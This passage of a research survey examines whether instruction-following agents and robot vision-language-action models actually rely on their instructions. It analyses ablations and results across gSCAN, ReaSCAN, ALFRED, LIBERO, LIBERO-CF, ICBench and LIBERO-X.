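| E (small circles) | 35.0% | 87.3% | 99.0% | 43.2% | 99.8% |
| D (south-west) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
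| H (pull while spinning) | 22.7% | 33.6% | 22.2% | – | 22.9% |

The flaw in gSCAN's scenes can't explain scores this high. An agent that understood only one of the two words in split B would reach 61% at best. A model that is right on 99.9% of all examples must be right on at least 99.8% of those that require both words. Random distractors made the baseline's 55% hard to interpret, but they matter much less when scores are near 100%.

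These models therefore do combine "yellow" and "square", but the training data alone did not make them do it. With the same data, removing cross-modal attention lowers the score by only about three points on ordinary examples but by 68 on split B. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues removed the part of the graph network that passes information between objects, its score fell from 98.6% to 91.1% on ordinary examples but from 99.1% to 44.2% on yellow squares. A model can follow familiar commands well without learning a rule that extends to new ones, and its design helps determine whether it learns one.

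A design that works on one set of splits can fail on another. Qiu and colleagues tested their transformer on their own harder examples, in which the command describes the target by its position relative to another object. Cross-modal attention raised the score from 10.8% to 49.6% when the target was a yellow square. But it lowered the score from 86.3% to 59.3% when the target was north of the other object, a relation missing from training. The later transformer by Sikarwar and colleagues scored at least 96.5% on all of these splits, so the conflict can be avoided, but this took further changes to the design.

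gSCAN also helps the model by giving it separate numbers for each object's colour, shape and size. A one-layer transformer can then find a yellow square by counting matches between words and properties, as described earlier. This is a simple form of composition, but a real one, because it works for combinations that the model has never seen.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, grades such tests on Robert Hadley's scale. A model meets the weakest level if it handles new sentences in which every word is in a position it also held in training, and the strongest if it handles words in positions they never held in training. By this standard, "yellow square" is a weak test, because training includes both "yellow circle" and "blue square". The survey also distinguishes a model's behaviour on new combinations from how it represents them internally,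 and high scores on a split are evidence only about behaviour.

The failures on D and H are further evidence that these models have not learned a general ability to compose. The 2021 transformer combines colours with shapes almost perfectly but never combines walking west with walking south. Its scores on most splits also fall sharply with less than about 40% of the training set, or roughly 145,000 examples, even though the language has only a few dozen words at most. When Qiu and colleagues removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the language, the model needed more than 80% of the smaller training set, perhaps because there were fewer combinations from which to learn the rule.

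Most of the remaining room for improvement is in ReaSCAN. In a comparison in *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a transformer guided by the grammar of the command averages 85.2% over the seven splits, against 82.2% for the 2022 transformer. The grammar-guided model scores 97.3% on A2 and 92.5% on C1 but only 21.7% on C2, as expected if the training data don't contain the answer. *NeSyCoCo* combines a neural network with symbolic rules, and did better than earlier purely neural models on the B and C splits. That may be because its rules supply a distinction that the training data leave open, in which case its designers, rather than its training, solved C2.

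*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) argues that gSCAN and ReaSCAN mainly test whether a model can find the target, because the route usually follows directly from the target's position. It proposes TransGrid, a task in which the model has to work out a sequence of interacting actions from a goal. It also treats distractors as a possible problem, because when a model fails in a visually complex scene, an experimenter may be unable to tell whether it failed to combine what it knew or failed to make out the scene.

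An experimenter can't hold out "yellow square" from a large language model trained on much of the web. Sikarwar and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the colours and shapes in a written description of the grid with invented words. The command still used ordinary English, so the model had to learn from 30 examples in its prompt that, for example, "dax" meant red and "qon" meant circle. OpenAI's Codex found the object in 95% of cases with ordinary words and 25% with invented ones. Codex dates from 2021 and the test had only 20 questions, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. But invented words let an experimenter control which combinations are new, even for a model whose training data are unknown.

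## ALFRED: household scenes whose distractors were not controlled

gSCAN and ReaSCAN choose the objects in a scene to suit the command. ALFRED starts with a furnished room, and the distractors are whatever else the room contains. If the task is to heat a potato, the kitchen may also hold an apple and a loaf of bread, but no rule ensures that it holds anything an agent might fetch if it misread "potato".

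### How ALFRED builds a task

Shridhar and colleagues define each task by its type, the room, the class of object to pick up and the destination. Three of the seven task types are to clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. The other four are to put an object somewhere, put two of the same kind somewhere, stack one object in another and move both, and examine an object under a lamp. The objects come from 58 classes and the destinations from 26 classes of receptacle, such as tables, drawers and fridges. The 120 rooms are split evenly among kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms.

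A program places the objects and the agent at random, within common-sense limits that let a fork, but not an apple, start in a drawer. For each of 2,685 tasks, a planner with full knowledge of the room produces three demonstrations from different starting arrangements, with an average length of 50 steps.

The average room in ALFRED has about 22 tasks, so recognising the room doesn't tell the agent what to do. This is partly deliberate, as the program that picks tasks favours combinations that are still rare, to weaken any policy that ignores the instruction and always does a common task in that room. The program does not choose the distractors.

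In the training data, each exact arrangement of objects still occurs with only one task, as in LIBERO-Object. But each training room has roughly 65 random arrangements, so they are harder to memorise, and memorising them would not help with a new arrangement.

At least three people watched a video of each demonstration. Each wrote a goal, such as "Put the watch on the coffee table", and step-by-step instructions that also describe the route. According to *Are you doing what I say?* (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021), the goals average ten words, and the instructions average almost seven steps of twelve words each.

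ALFRED tests agents on new demonstrations in rooms from the training set ("seen") and in new rooms ("unseen"). There are four unseen rooms for validation and eight for the final test. This split measures how well an agent copes with new places. Unlike gSCAN's compositional splits, it does not deliberately withhold any combination of words from training.

### What counts as the right object

Success in ALFRED depends on object class. If the goal is "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", any heated potato slice on any counter will do, so a second potato is another target, not a distractor. An instruction may specify "the blue pencil on the right", but another pencil would also count. Such descriptions would be hard to enforce because people describe the same object differently. For example, three people called the same cloth a rag, a pink towel and a red cloth.

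Any competing object must therefore belong to another class, and a scene may often have none. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) discusses an instruction to put a washed potato slice on "the white table". Its planner, a large language model, receives the class names of the objects in view, such as "DiningTable", but not their colours. It can still complete the task if it finds that the room has only one table. A black coffee table in the same room would make "white" matter, but ALFRED has no rule for adding one.

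By a rough estimate, a skilled agent that does one task per episode without reading the instructions could succeed at most 4.5% of the time (120/2,685), assuming a room's tasks are equally common. The true ceiling is higher because ALFRED checks only the final state of the room and allows up to 1,000 steps per episode. An agent could do several common tasks in turn and succeed if one of them was the right one. ALFRED also reports a path-weighted score, which reduces the benefit of this strategy by giving half credit to an agent that takes twice as many steps as the demonstration.

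### Whole tasks were too hard for the ablation

Shridhar and colleagues trained a baseline model, Seq2Seq, with and without language. To use an object, the model has to mark the object's pixels in the camera image. In seen validation rooms, Seq2Seq completed 2.4% of tasks with language and 0.0% without. In unseen rooms, it completed 0.1% with language and 0.0% without.

The 2.4% is about 20 successes in 820 episodes, so language probably helped. But the comparison is weak evidence of how much an agent needs the instructions in these rooms, because both versions lacked the skill to finish most tasks. Even with full instructions, the baseline scored below the 4.5% that a skilled agent could reach by guessing one task per room. A version without vision also scored 0.0%. People completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

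Scores stay low even with partial credit. In seen rooms, the baseline met 9.4% of the goal conditions, compared with 5.9% without language and 5.7% without vision. In unseen rooms, all three versions scored between 6.5% and 6.8%.

### Sub-goals as a natural experiment

The same team also tested the baseline on individual sub-goals (a task has 7.5 on average). They replayed the expert's actions up to the start of a sub-goal and then let the model take over. The table gives path-weighted scores as percentages.

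| Sub-goal | Seen, without language | Seen, with language | Unseen, without language | Unseen, with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 28 | 49 | 17 | 21 |
| Pickup | 22 | 32 | 9 | 20 |
| Put | 71 | 80 | 31 | 51 |
| Slice | 19 | 23 | 8 | 14 |
| Clean | 64 | 82 | 13 | 21 |
| Heat | 87 | 85 | 86 | 88 |
| Cool | 89 | 87 | 75 | 94 |
| Toggle (such as switching on a lamp) | 90 | 97 | 4 | 54 |

These scores help explain why so few whole tasks succeed. The simplest task is to go to an object, pick it up, go to the destination and put the object down. Multiplying the four scores for seen rooms with language gives 6.1%, close to the 6.3% the baseline achieved on such tasks. Without language, the product is 1.2%, and the baseline achieved 0.0%. The close match is partly luck, since the sub-goal scores are path-weighted and cover all task types.

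In seen rooms, language adds 21 points to Goto and 10 to Pickup but makes almost no difference to Heat and Cool. We would expect this if the instruction matters most when there are many candidates. A kitchen has many places to go and many things to pick up, but usually only one microwave and one fridge. Shridhar and colleagues describe heating and cooling as "mostly object-agnostic", because the agent can learn to use a microwave whatever it is holding.

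Other results fit less well. In seen rooms, language adds 18 points to Clean, although a kitchen usually has only one sink, and only 4 to Slice, although there may be several foods to cut. The ranking also changes if we use the chance-corrected score with the no-language result as the baseline, which measures the share of the possible improvement that language provides. By that measure, Toggle gains 0.70 and Clean 0.50, ahead of Goto (0.29) and Pickup (0.13). Heat and Cool are still at the bottom, so the finding that language hardly helps with them in seen rooms is more secure than the order of the others.

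In unseen rooms, the results for Heat and Pickup fit the pattern, since language barely changes Heat and more than doubles Pickup. But language also raises Cool by 19 points and Toggle from 4 to 54, and the number of fridges or lamps is unlikely to explain these gains. The word "fridge" may help the model recognise an unfamiliar-looking fridge or decide what to do with it, even when the room has only one.

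Chance may also have affected the results. The four unseen validation rooms probably include only one kitchen, so the result for Cool may depend on a single fridge. Scores also changed greatly when Shridhar and colleagues added progress tracking to the model's training. With the same instructions, its score in unseen rooms fell from 54 to 32 on Toggle and rose from 21 to 57 on Clean.

Language helps Goto less in unseen rooms, where the gain is 4 points instead of 21. This may be because Seq2Seq's attention there is on the instruction step it should be carrying out barely more often than chance. Chiang and colleagues found that it attended to the right step 35% of the time in unseen rooms, against 33% for random attention. In seen rooms, the figures were 59% and 29%. However, attention to the right step only weakly predicts success. A later model, MOCA, attended to the right step less often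 than Seq2Seq in seen rooms (45%) but completed about five times as many tasks.

The sub-goals also differ in more than the number of candidates. When Heat begins, the expert has already picked up the food and walked to the microwave, so a model without language could use the microwave in front of it even if the kitchen had three. Goto leaves more of the choice to the model, but part of its 21-point gain may come from directions in the instructions, such as "turn left", rather than from the name of the target. A cleaner experiment would add a second possible target to the same room and let the model take over before the expert approaches either one.

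### Later tests of language

In *ALFRED-L*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022) tested stronger models. In one experiment, they retrained the models with the goal but without the step-by-step instructions. In another, they left training unchanged and removed words about direction and position from the test instructions. The table gives success on whole tasks in seen validation rooms.

| Model | Full text | Goal only | Spatial words removed |
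|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| MOCA | 19.1% | 18.7% | 15.2% |
| HiTUT | 25.2% | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Episodic Transformer | 31.5% | 31.1% | 20.3% |
| Episodic Transformer with extra synthetic data | 44.7% | 44.1% | 35.2% |

Akula and colleagues conclude that the models don't use language effectively. The goal-only results are weak evidence for this, because the goal still names the object and the destination, and ALFRED accepts any object of the right class. These results show that the detailed steps add little to the goal, but they don't show that the models could also do without the goal. The larger drops in the last column may be partly due to unfamiliar text, since removing the spatial words turns one instruction into "Turn sink".

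The Seq2Seq result also conflicts with the original ablation. Shridhar and colleagues found that the model completed 0.1% of tasks in seen rooms with the goal alone, and 2.3% with the steps alone. The later study reports 3.6% with the goal alone and does not explain the difference.

A third experiment is better evidence that the models often failed to follow the instructions. Akula and colleagues added a final step to tasks, such as "Walk back to the microwave". The success rate fell from 31.5% to 2.6% for the Episodic Transformer and from 44.7% to 9.2% for the version with synthetic data. The agent could stop up to 1.25 metres from the right place and still succeed. With a limit of half a metre, every model scored zero. However, every training task had ended with the agent handling an object, so the test required a new order of actions as well as attention to the added words.

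### ALFRED in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents usually separate planning from movement. For example, a language model may turn the goal into a plan, while other programs recognise objects, build a map and steer. The table shows success on ALFRED's final test for agents that receive only the goal. Most of the figures come from Zhai and colleagues, and those for OPEx come from *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

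| Agent | Labelled examples for the planner | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FILM (2022) | Full training set | 25.8% | 24.5% |
| CAPEAM (2023) | Full training set | 47.4% | 43.7% |
| OPEx (2024) | 70 episodes | 43.5% | 41.3% |
| Socratic Planner (2025) | None | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| FLARE (2025) | A few | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| AtomTree (2026) | None | 39.9% | 41.2% |

*RePlan-Bot* (2026) reports 49.2% in seen rooms. Most of these agents do about as well in unseen rooms as in seen ones. The older models depended much more on familiar rooms. *ESCAPE* (2026) lists MOCA at 26.8% in seen rooms and 7.7% in unseen ones. Guessing one task per room would succeed only about 5% of the time, so success rates above 40% are good evidence that the best agents use the goal. It is less clear how much of the goal they need, because the rooms may lack competing objects.

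General-purpose models can do better. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 40 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld, a text version of ALFRED. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 tasks and OpenAI's Astra completed 29, while three models with downloadable weights each completed between four and eight. The sample is small and combines two benchmarks, so these results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

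ALFWorld by itself is nearly solved. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.1% after reinforcement learning. *ControlScope* (2026) reports that two versions of its agent succeeded in all 134 trials in unseen rooms, and a third in 127. Using text removes the difficulty of recognising objects and marking their pixels, which was a large part of the original problem. In the visual version, giving OPEx perfect information about depth and object identity raised its success in unseen validation rooms from 35.9% to 59.4%.

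*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen et al., 2026) uses ALFRED to compare memory and reasoning modules. EB-ALFRED, part of EmbodiedBench, replaces individual movements with actions such as "pick up" applied to objects in the scene. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) reports separate EB-ALFRED scores for six groups of tasks, including Visual and Spatial. *Vanguard* (2026) scores individual steps, and the larger of two Qwen3-VL models gets 74.2% right. Neither kind of score shows how often an agent chose the wrong object. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026) blocks invalid combinations of actions and objects during training, which prevents some wrong choices even if the agent doesn't understand the instruction.

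Published analyses of failures don't isolate wrong-object errors either. Shi and colleagues attribute 27% of OPEx's failures to not finding the goal object and put 38% under "others". For the older FILM, they quote 25% for language-processing errors, which could include choosing the wrong target or the wrong type of task. Zhai and colleagues sort FLARE's failures into planning, navigation, perception and interaction. Fetching an apple instead of a potato could count as a planning error if the plan named the apple, or as a perception error if the agent mistook the apple for a potato.

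Huang and colleagues describe one clear case of a wrong destination. A DeepSeek model washed a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub", but the task required "BathtubBasin", which the simulator treats as a separate receptacle. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake and then corrected it. A person might well accept either place, so the simulator's labels explain this error at least as much as a misread instruction does.

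None of these recent studies appears to remove the whole instruction from a modern ALFRED agent or replace it with another that is valid in the same room. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026) comes closest, as it can change the destination from a plate to a shelf while the agent is working. This is meant to test replanning, but the same setup could show whether new words redirect the agent, provided that the room contains both destinations and the experimenter records which one the agent uses.

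## Robot benchmarks with one task or several tasks per layout

Each training room in ALFRED has roughly 65 random arrangements of objects, or layouts. Robot benchmarks tend to have far fewer, often just one per task. In LIBERO, the objects' starting positions vary by only a few centimetres between demonstrations of a task. Li and colleagues report that the starting regions are 5 by 5 cm squares in LIBERO-Object and mostly 2 by 2 cm squares in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. Whether a robot needs its instruction therefore depends mainly on how many tasks start from the same layout.

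### Why robot data tie each layout to a task

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. Developers then train it on demonstrations from many robots and fine-tune it on a smaller set for a specific robot and its tasks. This last set can be very narrow. For example, each ten-task LIBERO suite has only 500 demonstrations.

Lian and colleagues blame the problem on the habit of repeating one task in a fixed scene, which is presumably convenient because the operator only has to put the objects back after each attempt. The fine-tuning data therefore cover only a few of the many tasks a scene allows, as Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Vision Overrides Language*. The robot may have practised the others, but only in different scenes. The instructions are also repetitive. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data in which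 fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

LIBERO's task generator starts with an instruction, based on templates from videos of human activities, and then chooses a scene to suit it, much as gSCAN's generator does. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another, not to test language. In their experiments, meaningful task descriptions worked no better than task IDs. So even when a LIBERO robot needs its instruction, it may need it only as a label for the task.

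### LIBERO's four suites

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, extracted the scenes and goals from LIBERO's task files. The last column below is calculated from their counts, assuming that every task is equally frequent and the robot completes one task per episode.

| Suite | What differs between the ten tasks | Tasks per layout | Goal-blind ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
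| Spatial | Where the two identical bowls start | 1 | 100% |
| Object | The object to put in the basket, and the layout | 1 | 100% |
| Long | The room and a longer chore | 1, except for one room with 2 | 90% |
| Goal | Only the goal | 10 | 10% |

In Spatial, the objects' positions change, and each arrangement has one task. Trinh and colleagues list it as a single scene because the room and the objects stay the same. In Long, the exception is a living room with two tasks, where the robot has to put either soup and tomato sauce or cream cheese and butter in the basket. If both tasks start from the same arrangement, a policy that ignores the instruction can get only one right.

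Goal has ten tasks, all possible from the same starting layout. Four are to open the middle drawer, open the top drawer and put the bowl inside, push the plate in front of the stove, and turn on the stove. Three more are to put the bowl in other places, two are to put the wine bottle in different places, and one is to put the cream cheese in the bowl.

### Training a robot without its instructions

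Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on all four suites with the instruction hidden, and compared it with the same design trained normally.

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The score on Goal not only matches the 10% ceiling but also shows that the model could still handle objects. A policy that can't see the instruction behaves the same way whichever of the ten tasks the experimenter has in mind. If *pⱼ* is the probability that it completes task *j* in an episode, its success rate is

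$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j$$

A success rate of 9.8% therefore means that the robot completed an average of 0.98 of the ten tasks per episode. The model with instructions completed the requested task in 97.4% of episodes. Without the instruction, the robot could apparently still perform the tasks almost as well but could not tell which one was requested.

On Long, the shared living room could explain the whole six-point drop. A fifth of the episodes take place there, and a robot that can't tell the room's two tasks apart should fail about half of those episodes, which would lower the score by about nine points.

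The LIBERO-Object result is the clearest evidence that a model can succeed without instructions even when a scene contains many possible targets. *Encoded but Not in Control* gives each LIBERO-Object scene six instructions, each naming a different target, so a person looking at the table would see at least six reasonable requests. Guessing among them would succeed 17% of the time, but the model without instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time because the layout revealed the target.

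The model may not have needed to recognise the target. Li and colleagues found that the target is always in one of two positions across the ten Object tasks. A robot that always reached for the more common position would find the target in at least half of the tasks, and it could use the rest of the layout to tell when to reach for the other. Even a robot that does use the instruction could learn to associate "ketchup" with a position on the table instead of with the object.

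In Lian and colleagues' RoboCasa experiment, described at the start, hiding the instruction lowered the success rate by only 3.2 points. They ran each of the 24 tasks 50 times, or 1,200 episodes per model, so chance could produce a gap of that size. The training and test scenes were also very similar, which let the model work out what to do from the scene alone. However, both models failed more than half the time, and a robot that often fails at handling objects benefits less from knowing what to do.

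Lian and colleagues' experiment on the BridgeDataV2 and Fractal demonstrations is harder to interpret. The model without instructions fitted those data fairly well but almost never succeeded on SimplerEnv. They suggest, plausibly, that it had learned to infer the task from details such as lighting or background, which were different in the simulator. But the test used only four SimplerEnv tasks, each with different objects (a spoon and a towel, a carrot and a plate, two blocks, and an aubergine and a basket), so a person could probably guess each task from the scene. The near-zero score is therefore evidence that the shortcut fails in unfamiliar surroundings, not evidence that several tasks are possible in each test scene, as they are in Goal.

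Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes. They did this on a small scale with a real robot arm, recording 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in one shared scene. Their ordinary VLA then succeeded in 59% of 120 trials. If each scene held all four vegetables, the goal-blind ceiling would be 25%, so this is good evidence that the robot used the instruction. Their own training method, LangForce, rewards the model when its internal representation of the action helps to predict the instruction. It raised the score to 81%, so better data and a better training objective can work together.

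### Taking the instruction away at test time

Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from three VLAs that had already been trained with it. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

With instructions, all three models scored at least 95% on every suite except Long, where the lowest score was 85.2%. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT performed almost the same as Lian and colleagues' model, even though OpenVLA-OFT had instructions throughout training. π0 did much worse, even on Object, where the layout reveals the target. By the calculation above, its 3.4% on Goal means it completed only about a third of a task per episode on average. A robot that was only unable to choose between tasks would still have completed one,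 so the missing text probably disrupted π0's movements as well.

An uninformative instruction can be less disruptive than no instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a version of π0 with an added steering method, using commands such as "do something" for every task. The model succeeded on 96.2% of Object episodes, 79.0% of Spatial and 69.4% of Long, but only 5.4% of Goal. The steering method may also have helped, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

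Xie and Alanwar found that when OpenVLA-OFT can't read the instruction on Goal, it carries out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeds only when that is the task requested. It follows a paraphrased instruction 97% of the time and a list of the instruction's content words 74% of the time, so it has not simply memorised ten exact sentences.

In the instruction swaps described at the start, each OpenVLA-OFT policy had trained on one suite. Xie and Alanwar also trained a single policy on all four suites, and it followed the new instruction 98% of the time on Goal and 0% on Object. So the same network can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another.

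Besides differing in whether the robot needs the instruction, the two suites also differ in whether it has practised the swapped task in the layout where it is tested. On Goal it has, while on Object it has practised that task only in another layout. Part of the gap in scores may therefore reflect how well the robot transfers a skill to a new layout. A high score on Goal also doesn't mean that the robot would follow an instruction beyond the ten it has practised there.

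Xie and Alanwar tried to test the cause directly by making the image reveal the task on Goal. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task. The resulting policy still followed a swapped instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a policy trained without the squares, so in this case making the instruction redundant did not make the policy ignore it. Xie and Alanwar think the model could already use the instruction when fine-tuning began, and so gained little from learning the colours. A layout may also be an easier cue to learn than a coloured square.

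### LIBERO-CF: another possible task in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test such swaps more widely. It keeps LIBERO's layouts but gives the robot a different feasible task, one it has seldom or never practised in that scene. The benchmark has 50 tasks in four suites. The targets in CF-Spatial (15 tasks) are objects that were in the background during training. CF-Object (10) uses a different target object, CF-Long (10) has longer chores with new targets, and CF-OOD (15) uses target objects that were not in the fine-tuning data.

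The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether it touched the object from the scene's original task. The table lists the requested object first.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 6.8% / 84.7% | 70.9% / 37.1% | 39.3% / 61.3% |
| CF-Object | 2.0% / 99.6% | 6.0% / 59.4% | 11.4% / 68.8% |
| CF-Long | 4.0% / 62.9% | 20.4% / 83.1% | 51.6% / 58.4% |
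| CF-OOD | 6.0% / 87.3% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 20.7% / 74.0% |

Some pairs add up to more than 100% because a robot can touch both objects in one episode. Touching is therefore a lenient measure, but the results are still poor. On CF-Object, all three models touched the right object less often than a robot picking one of the six objects at random, which would touch it about 17% of the time.

Scores for completing the new task are lower still, averaging 0.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 9.6% for π0 and 13.2% for π0.5. The same models completed the old task, which was not the one requested, in 78.6%, 45.0% and 60.9% of episodes, respectively. The low scores on the new tasks partly reflect a lack of training on them, so the high scores on the old tasks are better evidence that the robots ignored the instruction. On CF-Spatial, for example, π0 touched the requested object 71% of the time but finished only 34%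 of the tasks.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the old target was drawing the robot away by removing it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeating the instructions. Contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on average, and success rose from 20% to 40%. This fits their explanation, but removing any object leaves the robot fewer wrong things to touch, so a fairer control would remove a different object. Even without the old target, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object only 31.9% of the time.

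They also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the VLA. Their method calculates two actions at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

With *ω* = 1, the robot behaves as usual, and a larger *ω* gives the instruction more weight. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied the action without the instruction, π0.5's contact with requested objects rose from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success from 13.2% to 21.7%. The method can only amplify an influence the instruction already has. For OpenVLA-OFT on CF-Object, contact rose only from 2.0% to 3.8% and success stayed at zero, so the instruction seems to have had almost no useful effect on its actions in those layouts.

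LIBERO-CF has no counterpart to LIBERO-Goal, so its results mostly describe robots trained on one task per layout. It also leaves the objects in their original positions. Zhang and colleagues reran most of LIBERO-CF for *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and added tests that move the requested object.

### ICBench: instructions that contradict the scene

Every LIBERO-CF instruction can be carried out. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICBench, a benchmark that instead changes a word or two of each instruction so that it no longer fits the scene, then tests whether the robot does the original task anyway. ICBench covers 30 tasks from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, with 50 trials of each version.

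Four kinds of change make the instruction contradict the scene. The first gives the object a false property ("pick up the white bowl" when the bowls are black), the second gives the destination a false property ("the black plate"), and the third does both. The fourth replaces a spatial word, so that "on the table" becomes "under the table". The results table shows success on the original task, first with the normal instruction and then averaged over the four kinds of contradiction.

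| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97% / 92% | 99% / 93% | 96% / 85% |
| π0.5 | 97% / 97% | 98% / 93% | 98% / 93% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% / 96% | 98% / 98% | 98% / 96% |

The largest drop from a single kind of change was on Goal, where π0 fell from 95.8% to 76.4% when the spatial word was wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the general pattern "linguistic blindness" and conclude that the robots act mainly on what they see.

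Ignoring language is a reasonable explanation for the results on Spatial and Object, where the layout is enough to identify the task, but it can't explain the results on Goal. OpenVLA-OFT scored 96% there with contradictory instructions but only 10% with no instruction, so it must have been using most of the sentence. The nouns are enough to tell the ten Goal tasks apart. "Wine bottle" and "cabinet" occur together in only one of them, so a robot told to put the wine bottle *under* the cabinet can still identify the task it has practised. It never needed the word "on", just as an agent in some gSCAN scenes doesn't need "red". High scores on this part of ICBench are good evidence that robots ignore adjectives and prepositions that never mattered in training, but not that they ignore language altogether.

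### What to do when the requested object is missing

ICBench treats any failure to do the original task as the right result. That makes sense when the object is missing, because someone who asks for a white bowl may have no use for a black one. It is less clearly right when the instruction gets a detail wrong. If there is only one plate and the instruction calls it black, a helpful person might reasonably assume that the speaker misdescribed it. In either case, the safest response is to leave the objects alone and say what doesn't match, or ask.

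The LIBERO policies can't do this because they output only movements. The closest they can come is to stay still, but successful demonstrations contain no examples of that. This is consistent with the results in *InstructMove*, where π0.5 tends to grasp something anyway.

A low success rate on an impossible instruction also doesn't show that the robot behaved well. It might have stopped, or it might have knocked the bowl off the table. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' remedy shifts the model's attention towards the more informative words of the instruction. It reduced π0's average success with contradictory Goal instructions from 85% to 42% and barely lowered its success with normal ones, but π0.5's success with contradictory instructions fell only from 93% to 90%. On a real arm, the adjusted π0 hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. This is safer than moving the wrong object, but it isn't a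 refusal. A better test would record separately whether the robot touched anything and whether it reported the problem, if it had a way to do so.

### LIBERO-X: six tasks per scene

*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) changes the training data as well as the test. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO as a whole. The scenes also contain competing distractors. One kitchen has a yellow, a green and a red bowl. One task is to put the yellow bowl on the plate and another is to put the green bowl there, so the robot needs the colour word to pick the right one.

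The test has five levels, each adding a difficulty to those before it. Level 1 moves the objects slightly and Level 2 moves them further. Level 3 rearranges them, for example by swapping the target with a distractor. Level 4 changes their appearance and adds unfamiliar or confusingly similar objects, and Level 5 rewords the instruction. All five models below trained on the new demonstrations.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
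|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% | 24.1% | 18.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.3% | 32.9% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| X-VLA | 30.1% | 22.6% | 10.3% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0% | 17.6% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

If a scene has six equally frequent tasks and each rules out the others, a robot that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 17% of the time. The limit is somewhat higher in LIBERO-X because some of its tasks overlap. For example, one kitchen has a task to close the bottom drawer and another to close it and put the green bowl on the plate, so a robot that always did the longer task would complete both. π0.5 scored 65.2% on Level 1, which is probably well above the limit and is good evidence that it uses the instruction. The evidence is weaker for the three models that scored near 30%.

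Low scores on LIBERO-X don't show that the models ignored the instruction. The benchmark provides about four demonstrations per task, compared with LIBERO's 50, and allows only 1.1 times the average human completion time, so many failures may come from slow or clumsy movement. The largest average drop, 12.7 points, occurs at Level 3, when the objects change places. A model that had learned where to reach, rather than which object the instruction names, would fail there, but so might one that understood the instruction and couldn't handle the new arrangement.

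Level 4 tests similar-looking distractors and unfamiliar objects separately. π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time with the distractors, not far below its 36.0% on Level 3, but only 7.2% of the time with the unfamiliar objects. The other four models had similar gaps, so competing distractors were a smaller problem for these models than objects they had never handled. Rewording the instruction at Level 5 lowered success by only another 3.3 points on average. The task itself stayed the same, so this measures how well the models handle new phrasing, not whether they need the instruction.

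Wang and colleagues also compared their LIBERO-X data with LIBERO-Plus, which has more than 20,000 demonstrations, most of them variations on LIBERO's original movements. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.9% on Level 1 after training on LIBERO-Plus and 29.0% after training on LIBERO-X. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied movements in LIBERO-X. But only the LIBERO-X data contained the scenes and tasks that Level 1 slightly alters, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from having six tasks per scene.

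## Experiments that vary the number of objects or tasks in a scene

A cleaner test than LIBERO-X would increase the number of tasks per scene and check whether the agent depends more on its instruction after each increase.

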